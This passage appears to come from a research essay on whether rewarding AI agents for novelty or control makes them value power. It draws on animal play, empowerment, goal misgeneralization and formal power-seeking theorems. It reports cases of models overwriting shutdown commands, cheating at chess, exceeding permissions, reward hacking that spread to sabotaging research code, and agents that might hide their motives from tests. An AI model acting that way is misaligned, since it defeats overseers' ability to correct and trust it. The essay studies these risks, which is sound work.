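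When asked which machine they would keep for work, 49% of the children chose the one with matching sizes. Only 31% chose it to get more things to play with, about what we would expect if they chose at random. Adults still preferred it for play, but less strongly than for work, and both groups chose the random machine more often for play. Asking about an imaginary machine isn't the same as watching children play, and some children may have just wanted surprising toys, but if play were mainly a search for control, we would expect the opposite shift.

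### Good situations and acquired skill

Empowerment measures the situation an agent is in, whereas play mostly changes what the player can do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of the word: the control the environment allows, the control the agent believes it has, and the control the agent can actually exercise. A beginner and a concert pianist at the same piano have equal empowerment in the first sense, because either could in principle press any sequence of keys. Years of practice increase only the control the pianist can actually exercise.

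Most of the formulas and experiments above measure control by what the environment allows, whether or not the agent has learned to do it. An agent that maximises this kind of control has a reason to walk to a piano, keep it in tune and stop anyone from locking the lid, but no reason to practise playing it. Skill discovery is closer to play because it rewards the agent for outcomes that it has learned to produce on demand.

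Play fighting also requires animals to give up control. A rat pinned on its back has few options, yet rats take turns being pinned and still seek out more play. A reward for having as many options as possible at each moment would discourage this. A reward for having options over a longer period might not, if letting a partner win keeps the game going and the agent has more control during a game than without one. Researchers would still have to show that this is why rats do it.

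Empowerment also doesn't fade once the agent knows its world. An open cell has an empowerment of 2.32 bits on both the first visit and the thousandth, by which time a count-based novelty bonus would have fallen to about 3% of its original size. Salge and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the agent has a reason to act even when it has nothing left to learn.

The same property can make the agent a poor explorer. Suppose it is in a large, familiar hall and could walk down a ten-cell corridor to a room it has never seen. In the corridor it can only go forward, go back or stay, so it has 1.58 bits of control per step instead of 2.32, and it gives up about 7.4 bits over the whole walk. Unless it expects more control in the new room than in the hall, it should stay in the hall. A young animal would often go and look. A rat's appetite for play also depends on how recently it has played,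 but an agent's empowerment in the hall is the same however long it has been there.

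## Whether a rewarded drive becomes something the agent values

An agent trained with a bonus for novelty or control pursues novelty or control throughout training. But the trained agent may want something else, or have nothing we would call a want.

### What a reward changes

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Suppose a single number, θ, determines whether an agent opens a door, and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). After the agent opens one, the basic update is

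θ ← θ + learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of opening)

If the agent had a 20% chance of opening the door, and the reward and the learning rate are both 1, θ rises by 0.8 and the chance of opening the next such door rises to about 36%. The result is the same whether the reward came from a novelty bonus, a control bonus or a key behind the door.

The AI researcher Alex Turner generalized from this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that we shouldn't expect even very capable policies to be reward optimizers. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify only if it preferred the reward signal to the pizza. Turner later added that the essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy without using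 a model of the world to plan. The pseudonymous writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in how agents are designed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, an agent that imagines sequences of actions, predicts the reward each would bring, and plans accordingly. If designers trained PlaNet with a control bonus, it would plan using predictions of that bonus. Salge and colleagues' block-world agents are an even clearer case, because they chose actions by calculating their own empowerment. Such agents plainly pursue control, but it is much less clear whether a policy does when a bonus has only shaped it through training.

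In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a similar puzzle about people. Whatever serves as reward in us should be simple enough to be an innate teaching signal but also something we try to achieve, and it is hard to find one thing that is both.

A record of past rewards also fits many motives. Steven Byrnes (2022, revised 2026), in *The technical alignment problem*, compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If someone caught every lie the agent has told, the two penalties are indistinguishable. Similarly, an agent that has earned a control bonus might want control, or it might want whatever its sensors register as control.

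### Four possible results

Imagine an agent that trains in simulated workshops with a control bonus and earns most of the bonus by unlocking machines. Its developers then remove the bonus and give it ordinary tasks. The training may have left it with a habit of unlocking machines, a liking for unlocking them, or a general wish to be capable. Or it may treat machines purely as a means and ignore them when they are no use. We could tell these apart once the machines stopped helping with its tasks:

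| What training left | A familiar machine that no longer helps | The same machine behind an unfamiliar obstacle | A new kind of control that the task doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Unlocks it | Gives up | Ignores it |
| Liking for unlocking machines | Unlocks it | Finds a way round | Ignores it |
| General wish for capability | Unlocks it if that lets the agent do more | Finds a way round if that lets it do more | Takes it |
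| Means to the task | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |

Real agents could combine several of these. Ngo and colleagues allow for policies that learn several goals at once. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might produce, predicts a mixture of motives.

An agent might stop treating control purely as a means because it no longer needs to check whether control is useful. Redwood Research makes this argument about an AI that performs well in training only because doing so serves some distant goal. Such an AI needs reasoning like "do well only if it helps". If doing well always helps, the condition never changes what the AI does, so that reasoning may fade during training and leave doing well as the goal. Similarly, an agent that gathers tools because they have always been useful could come to value gathering them for its own sake.

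This is plausible but speculative. A general-purpose agent reasons about means and ends in most of its tasks, so it is unlikely to lose that ability, although it might stop applying it to tools.

A control bonus has a stronger effect in the same direction, because it rewards control even when control doesn't help with the task. During training, an agent that took only the control it needed would receive less reward than one that took more. So if developers use such a bonus, they are directly selecting against agents that treat control purely as a means of completing the task.

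### The agent that collected keys

An agent can also come to pursue a means to a reward, even if the means itself was never rewarded. In the best-known example, a maze game that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, an agent collects keys to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward even though half of the keys were useless. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a 50-step detour would cut the value of the remaining chest by about 40%.

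Chests were plentiful during training, so an agent good at finding keys would do well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was also easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

The agent's behaviour looks more like an attraction to anything that resembles a key than a sign that it had come to value resources. A corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent already holds, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach them. An agent that valued a large stock of keys would have no reason to chase the ones it had.

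Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that such an agent has one set of values. In the game *CoinRun*, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

The agent had one network that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The first network had learned to move the agent right, even away from the place with the highest estimated reward, and neither network had learned to favour the coin.

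The problem was much smaller when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Such levels help because pursuing the intended goal in them requires different actions from pursuing its substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) identifies which levels do this in the keys game. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, it usually makes long detours.

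But more varied training may not prevent a general desire for capability. If the useful objects change from one task to the next, an agent with a fixed attraction to keys will earn little reward, so training should favour a broader drive. Ngo and colleagues point out that a wider range of tasks removes many accidental links between reward and particular features of the environment, but that training could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring resources, because many real tasks require them. An open-ended agent may therefore be less likely than the maze agent to want keys and more likely to want resources, unless its training includes many tasks in which extra resources are a waste.

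### How far the comparison with play holds

Evolution shaped rats' love of wrestling indirectly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes that animals learn throughout their lives, everything they have learned is lost when they die, and differences in reproduction slightly change the traits of the next generation. Pope is writing about how fast capabilities grow, but this cycle matters for motives too. Selection can preserve a reward system that teaches each new rat to seek out wrestling, though not what earlier rats learned about it. Gradient training changes the policy directly, so it does not need to build such a reward system first.

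A rat's drive to play continues to depend on its built-in reward system. When researchers block its opioid receptors, the rat works less hard for a chance to play. But a frozen policy keeps any tendency to seek control that it has learned, even if developers delete the reward bonus before deployment.

The agents Byrnes has in mind are much more like animals. Programmers would write their reward function, which would play the part of innate drives. The agents would also learn a sense of which plans are good, and it would keep changing while people used them. He thinks they would probably need a built-in curiosity drive early on, when they know nothing about the world. Designers could probably switch it off later, because the agents would have learned that information is useful and would seek it as a means to other goals.

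He considers curiosity dangerous because the agent may satisfy it at the expense of things people care about more. For example, an agent curious enough about the digits of π might cover the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. Designers might also switch the drive off too late, and they might have to find the right time by trial and error while working with agents that may already be trying to deceive them.

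An agent might keep its liking for exploration even if it continues learning after its designers switch the drive off. Byrnes warns that agents with many different goals would have a reason to prevent changes to those goals. An agent that valued exploring for its own sake and could influence its own training might try to keep that value.

The comparison with play therefore works best for agents that keep learning from a built-in reward, but part of it also holds for frozen policies. Natural selection and gradient training both act on behaviour and its results, so either can favour any motive that produces the right behaviour in familiar surroundings. This is how selection could favour a reward for opening boxes in Singh and colleagues' simulations. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison with people, who tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants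 as possible.

One essay suggests that selective breeding is a better analogy than natural selection for training an agent, because a breeder, like a developer, chooses which behaviour to encourage. But breeders have to wait for useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts each of the network's weights.

If animal play is a guide, an agent rewarded for an activity will most likely come to like that activity, since rats seem to want wrestling rather than capability in general. This is only mildly reassuring about a control bonus such as empowerment, because empowerment rewards control of almost any kind.

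### Turner's argument for intrinsic power-seeking

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished AIs that pursue power as a means from AIs that pursue it for its own sake, and noted that researchers had not explored the second kind in much depth. He suggested that an agent that was always rewarded during training for accumulating resources might adopt the goal of amassing as many as possible.

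In late 2024 Turner presented an argument for this kind of outcome that doesn't require a bonus for capability:

1. People will configure AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. The process will therefore reinforce the AI's power-seeking again and again.
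6. The parts of the network that it strengthens will put gaining power for the AI's own sake first, and not just gaining it for the user.

Turner concludes that the AI will seek power for itself when it can. In a mild case, it might reserve extra computing time in case it needs it later, or move a little of the user's money into its own account. In a serious case, it might copy itself to other computers as a backup. It could do these things without a secret long-term plan, and it might even care about people.

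The first two premises are probably true. Companies already sell agents that work on their own, and reinforcement learning is designed to reinforce successful behaviour, although how far that behaviour generalises is uncertain.

The next three are plausible if power means any control over resources, since an agent needs computing time to run an experiment and access to a server to repair it. Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Pan and colleagues of text-based social games, in which language models trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

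But an agent that reserves only the computers it needs takes no more control than its task requires, so the argument doesn't get to the worrying kind of power-seeking until premise 6.

Turner supports premise 6 by pointing out that an agent that wants power for itself and an agent that wants it temporarily for the task both take power-seeking actions. Rewarding those actions could therefore strengthen either motive. This is a good reason to think the reward doesn't determine the motive, but it doesn't show which motive is more likely.

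Turner published two versions of the argument, with different levels of confidence on this point. In one, the reinforced parts "likely" prioritize power and the AI likely seeks power for its own sake. In the other, both claims have only "a decent chance" of being true. The weaker wording is easier to defend. The maze agent shows that an agent can come to pursue a means as an end, but its interest in keys was narrow and somewhat confused.

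A control bonus would make premise 6 more plausible, because the training would then reward control that the task doesn't need.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and the ordinary instrumental pursuit of power. He argued that an agent handling all kinds of tasks for billions of people should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing time, even if it can't say what they will be for, much as people buy insurance. He did not see why it matters if the agent is prudent because part of its network has an "intrinsic" drive for power. Every agent, he said, has to stop deliberating at some level and just act, as our muscles contract on a signal from the brain even though we move our arms for a reason.

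Another commenter passed this on to Turner and paraphrased his answer. Turner said he meant that the agent as a whole would want power, not that small parts of the network have desires. He also said the agent would not be seeking power as part of a broader plan. Gwern said he did not understand the reply.

Gwern is right that prudence and a desire for power can look the same in everyday use. Suppose a spare server costs 1 unit and has a 5% chance of preventing a loss of 30. The expected saving is 1.5 units, more than the server costs, so both a prudent agent and one that likes having servers will buy it.

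But they should behave differently if the user proves that the loss can no longer happen. The prudent agent will cancel the server, whereas the agent that values servers will look for a reason to keep it. So Turner's distinction matters in practice, at least for an agent that understands its situation well enough to notice the server has become useless.

### Turner's predictions after two years

Turner drew two predictions from his argument, which he thought should apply to systems built within three years:

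- Compared with other goals, it will be easy to steer agents towards seeking power.
- Agents will seek power in situations unlike their training, but not in ways that seem to belong to a larger plan.

In tests reported in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), the language model Qwen3-30B Instruct showed behaviours such as avoiding shutdown and copying itself in 81.69% of cases when the prompt ended by encouraging them, and in 2.82% when it ended with a short discouragement. The model was therefore very easy to steer with prompts, but this supports Turner's first prediction only if similar prompts have less effect on unrelated goals, such as saving electricity or keeping files tidy.

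The evidence for the second prediction is also ambiguous. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI agents playing chess against a powerful program occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when they had been told that they could not win by normal play. This suggests that they cheated in order to win. In another experiment, models working through mathematics problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. This doesn't look like part of a larger plan. A model that had learned to put finishing problems above everything else would do the same, even if it didn't care about its own survival.

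Developers' incident reports from 2026 describe deployed agents that exceeded their permissions during ordinary tasks. This behavior fits the second prediction, but it could also result from excessive persistence.

A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gives more direct evidence of how reinforced behaviour generalises. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

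This supports the idea that training can reinforce more than the rewarded action. It also suggests that the same action can produce different motives, depending on how the model understands it. Premise 6 may therefore hold for some training set-ups and fail for others. For example, an agent that acquires resources with its user's explicit approval might learn quite different motives from one that acquires them by breaking a rule.

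Gwern thought in 2024 that both predictions had already come true, and that any flexible, intelligent agent would fulfil them. If he was right, further examples of the same kind will not help us choose between his explanation and Turner's. Turner himself called the predictions imprecise, and they cover systems built up to late 2027.

### How to tell a habit from an end

Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to distinguish agents that pursue goals from agents that follow fixed rules. They calculate how probable an agent's path would be in each case. In a small grid, one policy reliably went to the place where its target used to be, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for another policy, which had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

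The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in large environments, as they acknowledge. It also can't distinguish an end from a means, because an agent that fetches a key to open a chest is also pursuing a goal.

To test whether a capability bonus has a lasting effect, researchers could train two sets of agents on the same tasks, give only one set a bonus for control, and then remove the bonus and freeze the policies. They would then give all the agents tasks in which extra control is available but useless, and make sure the agents could tell it was useless, for example by checking that they predicted the results correctly. If the agents trained with the bonus took more of this useless control than the others, the bonus must have had an effect that lasted after it was removed.

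To find out whether rewarding control led the agent to value it, the researchers could test the agent with unfamiliar obstacles and new kinds of control, as in the workshop example. They could also increase the amount of task reward the agent must give up to gain control. An agent that gives up a steady amount of task reward for each extra unit of control, in many different settings, is behaving as if it values control for its own sake.

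Looking inside the network could help when either of two motives might explain the same behaviour. Turner favours training signals based on a model's internal activity, because signals based only on its actions can reinforce either motive.

Tests of behaviour also assume that the agent has no reason to disguise its motives. The maze agent could not have recognised a test, but Redwood Research expects an AI that wants to keep its influence to try to hide that motive from its developers. Such an agent might leave the useless control alone during the experiment and take it later.

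## Whether valuing capability amounts to seeking power

If tests like these showed that a trained agent values capability for its own sake, whether it would also seek power would depend on the kind of capability it values. It might value skill, like a pianist who practises every day, or resources and options, like someone who keeps a spare piano. It might also value control over others, like a conductor who enjoys making an orchestra obey.

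An agent that values resources, options or control over others for their own sake will seek power almost by definition, as long as it can get more of these than its task requires and doing so doesn't conflict with something it values more. How far it would go, and who would lose out, remain open questions.

An agent that values skill can often practise with what it already has. But if it wants to keep improving at chess without limit, more computing time and stronger opponents would help, so it may seek power as a means to skill.

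Skill and resources are also hard to separate in practice. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained two policies together. One learns skills with distinguishable results, and the other is rewarded for moving to places where those skills give the agent the most control. In a version of Crafter, the agent typically unlocked 7 or 8 of the game's 22 achievements without being rewarded for them, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method using intrinsic rewards. It gathered wood and saplings, made tools, and killed or dodged zombies. Early in training, it built a shelter from plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

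The agent gathered items in Crafter partly because the researchers measured its control by what it could do to its own inventory. They left out health and hunger because an agent can show control over its health by injuring itself. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a ball. It went to the middle of the arena when the measure included its own body and position, and to the ball when the measure covered only the ball. What an agent like this accumulates therefore depends heavily on which kind of control its designers reward.

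### Counting the goals that favour power

The best-known mathematical argument about power-seeking doesn't require an agent to value control at all. Five years before Turner argued that training could reinforce power-seeking as a motive, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best for most of the goals an agent might have. They defined the POWER of a state s as

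POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

A state s has high POWER if an agent there could do well at a wide range of goals. In the formula, R is a reward function, which gives each state a reward, and V* is the largest discounted total reward that an agent starting in s could expect under R. E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change its starting state, and the factor in front turns the total into a kind of average reward per step.

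Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a final state, A, where it stays forever. Right leads to a junction, from which it can go to one of three other final states, B, C or D. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only the final state matters.

Going left is best only if A has the highest of the four final rewards, which happens with probability 1/4, so going right is best for 3/4 of reward functions. The POWER of A is 1/2, the average of one random number between 0 and 1, and the POWER of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. The two figures of 3/4 measure different things. If rewards ranged from 0 to 10, the junction's POWER would be 7.5, but going right would still be best for 3/4 of reward functions.

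If A represents being switched off, most of these reward functions give the agent a reason to stay on. The conclusion doesn't depend on uniform rewards. Any four different final rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and A gets the highest in only 6. For each assignment that favours A, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D gives three that favour going right.

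Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, if the set of long-run outcomes one action leads to contains a copy of the set another action leads to, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one. This holds for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For less patient agents, the proof needs a stricter match between the two sets.

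An action that leads to more POWER is not always better for most goals. In one example, a step north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and a step north-east leads to one with 2/3. Yet going north-east is best for two-thirds of reward functions, because going north would be a detour.

These results concern agents that act optimally, which real agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to agents that someone could redirect by changing the settings of their decision procedure. Its simplest case is a game of *Pac-Man* that can end with the player being killed by a ghost, eating a cherry, or eating an apple. For every setting that makes the agent choose the ghost, two rearranged settings make it choose a fruit. The result does not cover an agent that would choose the ghost whatever its settings. An appendix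 to the paper strengthens the earlier theorem. In the small environment that Turner and colleagues used to illustrate that theorem, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any reward function, not just half.

But the count depends on what the rewards apply to. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder killed it. If rewards applied to the first action, at least four-fifths of rearrangements would favour a deadly action. If they applied to where the agent ended up, most would favour survival.

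### Control that depends on reacting

POWER and empowerment both measure control, but they can give completely different results. Suppose an agent takes a step, sees the result of a coin toss, and can then pull one of two levers. If the coin shows heads, the left lever leads to a red room and the right lever to a blue one. If it shows tails, the rooms are swapped. Once the agent is in a room, it can see the colour but no longer the coin.

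Researchers first defined empowerment using sequences of actions fixed in advance. An agent that chooses a lever before seeing the coin is equally likely to end up in either room, whichever lever it chooses. The colour of the room therefore carries no information about the plan, so the agent has 0 bits of empowerment before the first step.

But an agent that looks at the coin can always reach the room it wants. If the rooms have independent uniform rewards, a patient agent can expect 2/3 from the better room, while an agent with no choice would expect 1/2. POWER reflects this advantage because it assumes the agent can react to what it sees.

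A newer definition of empowerment, from Ji and colleagues, removes this disagreement by measuring control over whole policies instead of fixed sequences of actions. In the coin example, "go to the red room" and "go to the blue room" are two policies that reliably produce different results, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment.

Turner and colleagues point out another difference. Suppose an agent passes through one of two rooms and then ends in one of two final rooms. It has two possible routes if its first choice determines the final room, and four if it can choose again. Empowerment measured at any single step is 1 bit in both cases. But with independent uniform rewards and no discounting, the best route has an expected total reward of 1.23 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, because an agent with two free choices can pick the better room each time.

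Measuring control is also different from wanting it. In the earlier example, an agent with an ordinary goal values the junction only until it can use it to move on to B, C or D, where it has no options left. An agent that values control as an end would lose all its control by entering any of them, so it should wait at the junction for ever if it can. POWER therefore helps explain why an agent might collect options for later use, while an agent trained to maximise empowerment could collect them and never use them.

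### Usefulness and pursuit

Control can be useful for most goals without agents going to extremes to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

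He argues that the case for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but the usual arguments support only weaker ones. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is that it mainly concerns avoiding shutdown. An agent could avoid shutdown, or put itself in a good position to achieve its goals, in order to save whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

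Another objection is that designers could reverse the count. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If we replace A in the left-or-right example with nine such states, going left becomes best for 9/12, or 3/4, of reward functions. Either designers can solve the problem by adding states like these, or a sensible agent would see that the states are all much alike, and we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states. The second seems more likely. The ladder example supports it, because the answer there also changed with what we chose to count.

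Thorstad's remaining objection, probably the most important, is that a theorem about rearranged rewards doesn't show that an agent could easily have ended up with them. He gives the example that he would rather help an old woman cross the road than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible outcomes would increase the number of bad rearrangements without making him any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some rearrangements more likely than others.

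Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the argument to trained agents. They assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from all the reward functions for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue. If it continues, there are n states that it can keep returning to. They prove that at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 99% if n is 99.

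The proof uses the same kind of swap as before. If shutting down is best, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent could keep revisiting. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one such state makes it better to continue, because the agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly. The swap doesn't affect training because none of these states occurred in training, and no training state is reachable from the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent is patient enough.

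This argument depends mainly on the assumption that the goal is chosen at random. Training places no limits on the rewards of unfamiliar states, so randomly chosen goals would produce almost arbitrary behaviour in new situations. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on *CoinRun* were much more predictable. They ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, and this wrong goal was closely related to their training. If this is typical, we should predict an agent's behaviour from what training reinforced, not from the number of goals compatible with training. Thorstad's objection about rearranged rewards therefore still stands.

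### Agents that want control itself

Much of Thorstad's argument doesn't apply to an agent that already values control as an end. Such an agent pursues control whether or not control is useful, so we don't need to count reward functions to predict what it will do. The remaining question is how much it values control, since it might value other things more, just as Thorstad values the law more than the money in a bank.

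How readily an agent that values empowerment would harm people to gain more of it depends heavily on how long the gain lasts. Suppose an agent adds its empowerment, in bits, to its other rewards at each step, and counts a certain harm to people as a loss of 5. If the harm increases its empowerment for only one step, the harm is worthwhile to the agent only if it multiplies the agent's options more than 32 times, since 2⁵ = 32. If the increase is permanent and the discount factor is 0.99, each extra bit is worth 100 over the agent's future, so the harm is worthwhile even if it adds only about 3.5% to the agent's options.

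On the same scale, an agent with 10 bits of control would lose 1,000 units if it were permanently shut down. It would accept shutdown only if it valued obedience, or the people who want to switch it off, at more than 1,000 units. If it gives no weight to harm to others, any increase in control is worth having.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about how future systems will weigh such things. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model could recognise an unacceptable plan, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do during a long task, especially after training with a reward for control.

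Dreamland might work better on an agent that wants control than on the agents Thorstad used it to discuss. If the agent could reliably reach any of a million distinguishable states there, it would have about 20 bits of control. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar weakness, where an agent becomes obsessed with a many-setting switch because it is easy to control. Designers might therefore be able to satisfy such an agent with an elaborate toy. But if the agent understood that the toy ran on a computer that people could unplug, it would have a reason to protect the computer.

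### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

An agent might come to maximise control even if nobody rewarded it for it. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weights each one by how well it fits the agent's experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, so researchers study approximations such as Self-AIXI, which learns partly by predicting its own actions.

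In simplified form, the central equation is

variational empowerment = empowerment − D

where D measures how far the agent's policy is from the optimal one. Hayashi and Takahashi point out that D falls to zero as Self-AIXI learns. They conclude that variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and that optimal agents therefore seek control for its own sake as well as a means to reward.

But when D reaches zero, this means only that variational empowerment, which is a lower bound on empowerment, now equals it. The agent may still be in a state where it has very little control.

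Reducing D increases variational empowerment only if the agent's actual empowerment stays the same. Suppose an agent starts on an open floor, where it has 2.32 bits of empowerment, and its only reward comes from sitting in a locked cell. At first D is 1 bit, so its variational empowerment is 1.32 bits. Once it has learned the optimal policy, it walks into the cell and stays there. D and empowerment are then both zero, so variational empowerment has fallen from 1.32 bits to 0. AIXI would also go to the cell once it was confident that the reward was there.

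The equation also depends on an unusual substitution. In the standard method, D would compare two guesses about which actions the agent took, given what happened afterwards. Hayashi and Takahashi replace those guesses with the agent's policies.

They are right that power-seeking can have an intrinsic source as well as an instrumental one. If two regions offer the same reward, an agent with a control bonus will prefer the one that offers more control. AIXI has no such bonus, so to show that it seeks control anyway, they would need to show that high rewards usually require high empowerment. That claim is much closer to what Turner and colleagues investigated, and the locked cell shows that it can't be true of every goal.

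### Other agents in the same world

An agent that wants control only over its own situation may still try to control others. If a neighbour flips a light switch at random, an agent using the same switch may no longer control whether the light is on. If the neighbour stopped, the agent's control could rise from zero to 1 bit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent's empowerment can stay high among others that behave very regularly or submissively. It also predicts that agents competing for resources will defend places where they have a lot of control.

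In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its own control. When two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon each maximised their own empowerment, they cooperated if they were about equally strong, but if one was stronger, it came to dominate. It received no reward for dominating, which makes this one of the clearest examples of a drive for control over one's own state leading to control over another agent. Because cooperation depended on a balance of strength, it may not last if one agent becomes much more capable.

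In the same study, 125 simulated agents moved like a flock of birds. Agents in this kind of model normally settle on a shared direction, but the ones that maximised their own empowerment split into two groups heading in opposite directions. The researchers also defined an altruistic agent, which chooses actions that maximise another agent's empowerment. This differs from an earlier proposal by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who in 2019 suggested rewarding an agent for influencing what others do, whether or not they benefit. An agent that came to value that reward would directly want control over others.

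Rewarding an assistant for how much control a person has seems safer than rewarding it for how much control it has itself. The assistant can help, for example by unlocking doors, without guessing what the person wants. Turner and colleagues cite several studies in which maximising a person's empowerment produced helpful behaviour, while minimising it produced hostile behaviour.

But helping one person can harm another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward included the bystander. They then measured how often the bystander ended up with less control than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random:

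| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for serving the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

An assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm it would score about 50%, so several of these figures are unremarkable, but the 96% is a clear effect. Assistants that served an inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander, perhaps because its movements made it harder for them to tell which actions were helping the user. Assistants rewarded for the user's empowerment did less harm when they had more ways to act. They had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculations already assumed that it would move at random.

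The harm also took less obvious forms. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the trial because it couldn't pull them back. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would never help the user. Neither assistant had any reason to seek control over the bystander, or even to value its own capability.

Yang and colleagues then tested a reward for the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new reward increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user achieved fewer goals. Designers would also have to decide how much weight to give each person, and the assistant would have to know what every bystander could do.

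### How play differs

The drive to play differs from a novelty bonus or an empowerment reward in ways that affect how dangerous it would be in an artificial agent:

| | Play | Novelty bonus | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fade? | It declines with age in most species, but in young rats it returns after a few hours without play | Usually, as the agent's surroundings become familiar | No |
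| Does it stop under threat or need? | An immediate threat usually stops it; hunger and stress have mixed effects | Not by itself | No; danger gives the agent more reason to protect its control |
| Does it restrain itself towards partners? | Often, in play fighting | No | No, unless the reward includes the partner's control |
| Does it aim at skill or holdings? | At the activity itself, which may build skill | At new experience; rewards for learning progress come closer to skill | Mostly at options and the resources that provide them; some versions also reward usable skills |

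A rat has to show restraint and let its partner win sometimes to keep the game going, but an artificial agent strong enough to force others to take part would not have to. Even if training made it enjoy games with others, it might need a separate reason to care whether they wanted to play.

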